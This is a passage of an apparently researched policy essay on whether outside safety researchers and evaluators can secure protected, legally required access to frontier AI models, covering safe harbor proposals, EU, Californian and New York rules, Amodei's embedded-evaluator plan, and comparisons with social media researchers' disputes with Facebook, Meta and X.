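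The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is more closely connected to the proposal for embedded evaluators. Employees published the letter on 28 July, and six weeks later company leaders were using the same language to propose the evaluators. Dario Amodei had signed the letter. Support for slower development therefore did help outsiders gain access, but the decisive supporters worked inside the companies. It is unclear how much outside campaigners influenced them, since the attack alone could have persuaded them.

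The October dismissals and Apollo's essay came too late to have caused the September pledges. So did the signing of the Accord, although the negotiations before it might have influenced the companies. But the attack, the employees' letter, the July march and lawmakers' growing interest all came within a few months of one another, so dates alone can't separate their effects, and each may have strengthened the others.

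The order of events is more useful as evidence about spillover. On 5 November METR published its assessment of Anthropic's speed, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run. A company that feared helping campaigners could have delayed. OpenAI kept control over what METR could see and publish, which may be why it was willing to take the risk.

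The gap between the pledge and the agreements also changes the break-even point in the example from the 2023 debate. If companies promise further access worth 25 units but deliver 10, a campaign with a 10% chance of losing existing access has to raise the chance of success by ten percentage points instead of four to break even. Campaigners who count the September pledges as a victory without checking what evaluators received in November will overestimate how much pressure achieves.

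## From requests for protection to a legal right of access

OpenAI chose the evaluators it admitted in November 2026, and it can decline to invite them back. Researchers have been trying to limit this kind of discretion since 2024, first by asking companies to promise not to punish testers, and later by asking governments to make outside testing compulsory. Under such rules, a company couldn't lawfully retaliate against campaigning by withdrawing access it was obliged to give.

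### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to protect people who test their products in good faith. The Washington Post reported that an accompanying open letter had more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

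The companies' terms of service banned much of what a safety tester does, such as getting around a model's safeguards. A company could sue the tester or close the tester's account without giving a reason. The proposal had separate remedies for lawsuits and account closures.

Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. These rules usually require researchers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Without this promise, a company could try to sue them under American laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections. OpenAI had already argued in court that The New York Times in effect hacked ChatGPT while gathering evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The promise would not bind prosecutors, so researchers could still face criminal charges.

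A technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account, is harder to arrange because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore the accounts of those who acted in good faith. The draft commitment also bars a company from limiting research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests.

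"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but it withholds most of the details to protect their anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the companies were retaliating or automatic filters were responsible. In the one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It also added to its terms of service a threat to "come find" anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money.

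Southen's case looks more like retaliation than any documented case involving a frontier AI company and an outside alignment researcher. But Midjourney makes image generators, the dispute was about copyright, and the company may have objected to the images Southen generated rather than to the published criticism.

The evidence of favouritism is weaker. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The paper acknowledges that a backlog of applications could be part of the explanation. Its evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, which left out anyone who had been too worried to do this research at all. Still, if access depends on personal contacts, a researcher can lose it when a contact becomes less sympathetic to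 the field, even if the company never decides to punish anyone.

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor from traditional security research to "academic model safety research" and research on model vulnerabilities, though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research only, and each reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A critic can't rely much on a promise like that, because the company being criticised decides whether it applies. OpenAI's usage policies still applied to safety researchers in 2026, despite its wider safe harbor.

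Even a generous safe harbor protects only people who test released products. It gives nobody access to an unreleased model, so it would help a graduate student with an API account much more than it would help METR or Apollo Research.

### Protection for auditors

The requests had grown by January 2026, when Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine whole companies, with access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They defined four levels of assurance and recommended the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for every frontier developer. At the second level, which they proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant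 deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues ask companies and policymakers to adopt safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Safe harbors protect auditors from lawsuits, but a company that dislikes an audit can still hire a more agreeable auditor next time. The proposal therefore also includes standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a new body to supervise the auditors. These rules would work better than a bare promise not to retaliate, because outsiders could check whether the company had complied.

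The same rules might shut out campaigners. The paper says auditors must be "free from commercial or political influence", and a company could argue that an organisation lobbying for a ban on superintelligence fails that test. The requirement has a purpose, since few people who oppose a ban would trust such an auditor's finding that a model was dangerous. But it would require all auditors to maintain the neutrality that METR maintains by choice.

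Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. They know better than most what auditors need, but their employers would gain work and bargaining power if audits became standard.

### What current law requires

The European Union has come closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives one way to comply. A company that signs the code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already tested or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

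The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for monitoring, including to versions with few safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also agree not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules such as those on user data and disclosure. This is very close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for 16 months earlier.

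The company still chooses the evaluators, and the code gives a rejected applicant no right to demand access. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Vague wording could weaken the code, as it has weakened developers' duty under the Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The scope of that duty is uncertain. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A company could read the code's requirement for an "adequate" number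 of evaluators just as narrowly.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes how companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

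New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the Californian model. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also drawn on SB 53. In April 2026 AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, endorsed an Illinois bill that would add checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

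No federal law requires outside evaluation. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

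| Measure | Who gets access to models or staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators whom the company selects | AI Office can fine breaches of the AI Act; signing the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No outside researcher; the public and the state get information | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside researcher; the public and the state get information | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
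| White House Accord | Auditors or evaluators who work with the company | None |
| Amodei's outline (a proposal) | Embedded evaluators, government agencies and licensed testers | Government could block training, internal use or release |

### Government testers also depend on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release because companies let them. The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how limited this voluntary access can be. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests. But the institute could not properly check the final version, and OpenAI released the model. Transformer points out that the company had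 no obligation to listen to the testers.

A university researcher has little hope of insisting on a second look without a law, since even a government institute can't. OpenAI itself proposed a framework in June 2026 that would strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework's obligations have to come in a certain order and depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated.

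A stronger CAISI also might not help anyone outside government. It could hire outside researchers or share its findings with them, or it could keep its results secret. Researchers who worked through CAISI would depend on the administration's goodwill instead of the company's, and the administration could withdraw it too. In April the Commerce Department reportedly dropped Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's next director after the hiring process had begun.

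### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei developed the strongest proposal so far for a right of access over several months. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published at the same time, recommended that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the company, and that a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

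On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the industry's general pace. Government agencies or testers they license would have to examine every frontier model, and the government could block a model's release or internal use. All frontier companies would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised such access in September, but OpenAI's November pilots did not provide it. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public.

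*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) calls the outline's reception outside Anthropic chilly. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In September, Sacks had similarly accused large companies of exploiting fear of AI, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

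Critics who want tougher regulation also distrust the source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

The capture objection is partly right about licences and speed limits. A company with Anthropic's revenue can afford a compliance department more easily than a new competitor can, and a limit on the pace of progress may help whoever is ahead when it begins. The objection applies less well to embedded evaluators, who would examine Anthropic too and could publish information it would rather keep private. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to shield companies from stricter state rules or from lawsuits, though a company seeking a law that favours it would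 normally want that shield. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the relevant passages and agrees with both positions.

For outside researchers, the choice of evaluators is the part of the plan most open to capture. Companies could press for licensing conditions that only friendly or very large organisations meet. This could happen without bribery, because the few people who understand frontier AI well enough to write the rules move between jobs. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The assignment system Anthropic suggested in June would help if an independent agency ran it.

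Congress may not pass anything like this soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be ready to cooperate.

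### Who pressed for the rules

Other people did more than slowdown campaigners to bring about most of these rules. Holly Elmore said in 2023 that pressure makes companies open up. If she was right, we would expect the campaigners to have contributed to the rules.

The safe harbor proposal came from researchers who wanted to test models without losing their accounts. Two of its main authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well-known critics of the idea that superintelligence is imminent. OpenAI made its concession after reading a draft, which suggests that a specific request from respected academics can sometimes succeed without a public campaign. The concession was also an easy one to make, because changing the terms for testing public products is far easier for a company than admitting outsiders to its offices.

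In California, the push came from legislators and advocacy groups such as Encode. SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which had no audit requirement, passed the following year with Anthropic's support. Transformer reports that Anthropic also worked on New York's RAISE Act. Companies' support evidently helps a bill become law, but both laws Anthropic helped with let companies decide whether to admit outside evaluators.

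The European code has a clearer link to slowdown advocacy. Independent experts led the drafting, and the chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, and Marietje Schaake, who had signed the safe harbor letter. The Commission still appointed Bengio, and the largest American companies except Meta still signed the code. But Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and officials might treat a less eminent signatory differently.

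Some campaigners are also among the people seeking access. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2024 paper arguing that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. Its authors include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, who later spoke at the November protest outside Anthropic. Both had a professional interest in better access as well as a political interest in slower development.

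Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators owes the most to the demand for a slowdown. Under the November outline, the evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described, but Amodei first proposed them in September as the first step in a plan for pacing AI development. In this case, the demand came largely from inside the industry. Hallas says Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September sparked the new interest in AI reform. Some people who want to go further than Amodei also support the access provisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, but also supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

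Public alarm can also cause a backlash among politicians. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", treating a departing researcher's warning as a reason to distrust the reforms that followed. If lawmakers come to see outside evaluation as part of a slowdown agenda, campaigning could keep researchers from getting a legal right of access even if no company retaliates. But Sacks belongs to an administration that was already hostile to regulation, so the resignation probably changed few minds there.

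### Which rules would protect a researcher who campaigns

A technical safe harbor of the kind proposed in 2024 would work well for a researcher who tests a company's public models through an ordinary account and also speaks at marches against the company. Its protection depends on how the researcher behaves while testing, not on who the researcher is, and it bars the company from restricting work that may harm the company's interests. Most of that protection would disappear if the company alone decided what counts as good faith.

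To test unreleased models, a researcher must first be chosen by the company, and the existing rules offer little help with that. The European code protects evaluators from reprisals for testing models and publishing their findings, but not for speaking at a march. A company could leave the speaker's account alone and choose someone else next time. Published selection criteria would make an obvious exclusion easier to challenge, but the company could still give "conflict of interest" or "independence" as a respectable reason for it.

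SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't protect outside researchers whom a company chooses not to invite. These researchers may still benefit indirectly, because anyone, including people the company dislikes, can read published safety frameworks and incident reports.

Under Amodei's plan, a campaigner's access would depend on who assigned the evaluators. If the company chose them, it would have to admit somebody but could avoid its critics, much as OpenAI could in November. If an agency assigned qualified evaluators and gave reasons for rejecting applicants, the company would find it much harder to punish anyone, but the agency might still exclude campaigners in the name of neutrality. A law could address this by defining a conflict of interest narrowly, such as a financial stake or a paid role in a campaign against the company being examined, and by stating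 that signing a letter or attending a lawful protest does not count.

Legally required access would also change the break-even example from the 2023 debate. In that example, a campaign created a 10% risk of losing existing access worth 10 units, so it had to raise the chance of winning further access by four percentage points to break even. If a law guaranteed 8 of those 10 units, the expected loss would fall from 1 unit to 0.2, and the campaign would need to raise that chance by only 0.8 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a legal right of access would be worth most to the evaluators who now have the strongest reason to stay quiet.

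## Evidence from social media and other industries

Social media researchers argued with companies about access well before AI evaluators did. Platforms first gave researchers data voluntarily, some later restricted it, and the European Union has since required platforms to share some of it. In other industries, sociologists have tracked how hundreds of large companies behaved after activists targeted them.

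### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor there, studied how advertisers target political ads on Facebook. They got their data from volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Flux (2021) recounts that shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent the two a letter demanding that they stop using the extension.

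On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the team's accounts and access to the platform. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports Facebook's explanation that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to user profiles. Facebook also said it had spent months trying to give the researchers data in a way that protected privacy. Edelman (2021), in *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up*, pointed out that the company made it seem that it had no choice by citing a consent decree, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that restricts how it handles users' data.

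Two days later, Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the decree did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, Fortune (2021) reported. Levine noted that Facebook had by then acknowledged that its claim was inaccurate. The company then argued more narrowly that the decree required it to run a privacy programme and that the researchers had broken the programme's rules. CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* quotes Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor, who replied that the decree limits what Facebook shares, not what users volunteer.

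Edelson said the ban came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks suspicious, but the dispute over the extension was already about nine months old, so Facebook may have run out of patience. The inaccurate claim about the decree is more damaging, because Facebook presented its own decision as a legal duty.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts* adds that a lead engineer on the project also lost an account. According to Edelson, the ban cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project, some of whom were measuring vaccine misinformation. Small AI research groups would run the same risk if they relied on one well-connected evaluator for access.

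### The end of CrowdTangle

Meta, Facebook's parent company, owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread. Publishers used it to track their own stories, and researchers and journalists used it to track misinformation. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook called the data incomplete or misleading and repeatedly disputed stories based on it. In 2021 the company disbanded the team that supported CrowdTangle and stopped admitting new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024).

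Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that researchers and journalists had pleaded with Meta to keep it open. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) directs researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which the company says it designed to protect privacy and meet new legal requirements for sharing data. CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* describes a joint investigation by three journalism and transparency groups, which found that the replacement had fewer features. Researchers told the groups that getting access was slow, and some journalists could not get it at all.

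The effect of CrowdTangle's closure on research is poorly measured. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* presents a survey from May 2024, in which 88% of 36 respondents reported an impact. But the survey came three months before the closure, so many answers must have been predictions. People who relied on CrowdTangle also had the most reason to respond, and the coalition of researchers that ran the survey had an interest in access. The survey supports the conclusion that the closure disrupted a good deal of work, but not an estimate of how many projects ended.

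CrowdTangle is the social media case closest to spillover. Everyone lost the tool, including people who had never published anything that embarrassed Meta. If embarrassment was the reason, cautious researchers lost access because of what bolder ones had found. But Meta may have had other reasons, since the new European rules required it to build a tool of some kind anyway. An AI company could likewise end a testing programme for everyone and offer a weaker replacement, without ever refusing a particular critic.

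### X's prices and its lawsuit

In 2023 Twitter (now X) ended the free data access that many academic studies relied on. Charging everyone for access is hard to call retaliation, but it hurts university teams and small nonprofits more than commercial customers.

X was much more direct with the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it for leaving up what the centre considered disinformation. X sued the centre for breaking its terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts for its research. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other civil liberties groups argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. A federal judge dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, 2024; see also its *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s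 Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*).

X's lawsuit looks more like retaliation than OpenAI's subpoenas did, because X sued its critic. X relied on the kind of terms that, under the 2024 safe harbor proposal, AI companies would not enforce against good-faith testers. The dismissal spared the centre from paying damages, but it did not give anyone a right to X's data.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

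The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in October 2022, created such a right. It applies to the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to their data:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Posts and other material that any user can see | Internal data needed to study a risk to society |
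| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at research organisations whom a regulator has vetted |
| Who handles the application | The platform | A national regulator |

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that before the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what they could study. The regulator handles many of the most important data access requests because Meta, X and several other platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

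Someone who wants non-public data applies to a regulator of this kind, which every EU country must appoint. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

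These conditions mention commercial interests but not political ones, so a researcher who protests outside a platform's office can still qualify, and the platform can't pick a friendlier applicant instead. The European code for AI models gives campaigners much less protection because it lets the company select its evaluators.

Researchers had to wait three years after the law passed before they could use this right. The Commission adopted the detailed procedures in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) on 1 July 2025, and the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) announced that researchers could seek non-public data from 29 October 2025. A similar delay would be worse for AI evaluators, because GPT-4 had not been released three years before October 2025.

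Enforcement has been slow too. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation, its first decision that a company had broken the act, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). Blocking researchers was one of three violations. European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer get data independently and that X's application process was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days, or until about April 2026, to fix this. The violation concerned access to public data, which is the simpler of the two routes for researchers. If a company resists even this kind of access, researchers on two- or three-year grants may run out of money before the regulator can make it comply.

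Applicants in 2026 also have to know fairly precisely what they want. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate to the purpose. This protects users' privacy, but outsiders struggle to justify a request for records they have never seen. METR had the same trouble at OpenAI. After little more than a year, it is too early to judge the vetted route by published research, because a study needs an approved application, the data and then months of analysis.

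### Do targeted companies open up?

Meta and X are only two companies, and their reactions may be unusual. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, looked for a general pattern by tracking 300 American companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that appeared in the Fortune 500 during those years. They counted two kinds of challenge, boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues, and found 210 boycotts in news reports.

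Their theory is that pressure works indirectly. A company under attack tries to protect its image, perhaps by publishing a social responsibility report or creating a board committee for social issues. The report gives outsiders information, and the committee makes particular directors responsible, so the next activists find the company easier to influence. Nike, for example, resisted complaints about sweatshops for years. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for its factories and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it introduced both a report and a committee.

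The statistics give some support to the first part of the theory. Each additional challenge raised a company's odds of publishing its first report the following year by about 16%, and its odds of creating a committee by about 26%. The result for reports is weak and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test.

To measure openness, McDonnell and colleagues looked at how companies answered shareholder proposals. A company can concede, let shareholders vote, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude the proposal. If a company receives V proposals in a year, concedes P of them and tries to exclude N, its score is

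- (P² − P × N) / V² if P is larger than N
- (P × N − N²) / V² if N is larger than P
- 0 if they are equal.

Scores run from −1, for a company that tries to exclude every proposal, to 1, for one that always concedes. A company that concedes three of four proposals and tries to exclude the fourth scores (9 − 3) / 16 = 0.375.

McDonnell and colleagues then paired each of 121 companies that had adopted a report or committee with a similar company that had not, and compared their receptivity scores in the year before and the year after. The adopters gained 0.232 relative to the others, about half a standard deviation. But the other companies' scores fell by 0.147, so the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.085. The new reports and committees seem to have done more to prevent a decline in receptivity than to increase it. The difference between the two groups was still 0.212 four years after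 adoption.

The number of challenges had no significant direct effect on openness in this comparison. If AI companies behave similarly, a protest will do little for researchers unless it leads to a lasting change, such as a safety committee or regular risk reports, which could help them for years. Companies might also become less open again later. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that openness may attract so many new proposals that companies start excluding more of them.

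However, answering shareholders is very different from giving researchers access. Letting a proposal go to a vote carries little risk for a company, since only four of 1,181 proposals to the 250 largest companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Pairing similar companies also can't rule out hidden causes. For example, a new chief executive might both set up a committee and be friendlier to activists. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists target the most receptive and the most resistant companies, so simply comparing targeted companies with the rest would be misleading.

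### When activists refuse to work with companies

Joint projects are closer to what alignment researchers want. *Frenemies* (Odziemkowska, 2022) examines dealings between Fortune 500 companies and environmental groups. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe*, the data cover 500 companies and 136 groups from 1988 to 2012, with more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships.

Many companies looked for a partner only after the movement had attacked them, because they wanted to repair their reputations. But the attack also made partners harder to find, since a group that worked with such a company risked losing the approval of its supporters and peers. Groups that already cooperated with the companies' fiercest opponents handled this risk better.

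An earlier version of the research, *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), covered 118 groups and 300 companies. It quotes an executive who complained that "no one wanted to work with us". For a company that had not yet faced any attacks, a one-standard-deviation increase in attacks raised the probability of a partnership by 23% where ties between moderate and radical groups were common, but by only 2% where they were rare. Of the 118 groups, 90 never formed a partnership with a company.

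Companies that attract attacks differ from other companies in many ways. To isolate the effect of the attacks, Odziemkowska used the number of cases the US Environmental Protection Agency had brought against each company, assuming that these cases affect partnerships only by attracting activists. That assumption is debatable, because a company in trouble with a regulator might want a respected partner even if no activist had noticed. Odziemkowska answers that companies with partners did not get better results in their cases, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

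In this research, the companies under attack were willing to collaborate, but the activists held back. The 2023 pause debate mostly overlooked that possibility. If slowdown advocates treat cooperation with AI companies as a betrayal, some researchers may turn down access that a company would have given them. Holly Elmore's reaction to Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic was this kind of pressure, though it was directed at a future employee rather than an outside researcher. Groups that cooperate can also lose funding. According to Rotman Insights Hub, environmental groups that had collaborated with oil and gas companies lost more than half of their donations after the 2010 BP oil spill. METR and Apollo Research probably have less to fear, because groups that specialised in working with companies suffered less from their peers' disapproval.

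Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, found that a company's work with one environmental group reduced attacks from other groups too. This gives AI companies under pressure a reason to admit an evaluator. Campaigners therefore have reason to check what the evaluator is allowed to see before they ease the pressure.

### How far AI companies resemble these companies

Facebook and X acted against researchers because of the researchers' own methods or findings, not because of other people's campaigns. The disputes are therefore better evidence about whether companies retaliate against researchers for their work than about whether campaigning harms researchers who aren't involved in it. They also suggest that publishing a critical study can be riskier than protesting, since Edelson's position was closer to that of someone who publishes unwelcome results about an AI model than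 to that of a protester.

These cases also make the recent growth in AI evaluators' access look less secure. Researchers had used CrowdTangle for years before Meta closed it, whereas METR's deepest access began only in 2026. AI companies currently have reasons to want credible evaluators, but a series of findings that hurt sales, or a new owner, could quickly change that.

AI companies have better grounds for refusing access than platforms do. Researchers who collect public posts see what any user can see, and the main danger is to users' privacy. An unreleased model could help with a cyberattack, and its design is valuable to competitors. These are good reasons for caution, but companies can also use them as excuses. The FTC could contradict Facebook because Facebook had cited the FTC's own decree, but few outsiders know enough to dispute an AI company's claim that a visitor would endanger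 its model. A law that copied Article 40's exception for security and trade secrets would let AI companies object to almost every request for pre-deployment access. The law would work better if it specified how to provide access safely, for instance on the company's premises, as OpenAI did for METR.

Social media researchers also had ways to work without the platforms' permission. The New York team recruited volunteers, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate scraped posts. Evaluators of unreleased AI models can't do their work unless the company gives them access.

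Outside AI researchers have an advantage over misinformation researchers because AI companies hire some of their safety staff from the groups that study them, as OpenAI did with Balesni and Wang. A company that shut evaluators out would offend its own employees and people it hopes to hire. Platforms probably worried less about whether misinformation researchers wanted to work for them. But an AI company can keep the field's goodwill while quietly passing over one outspoken applicant, so its need for staff protects outside researchers as a group better than it protects any one of them.
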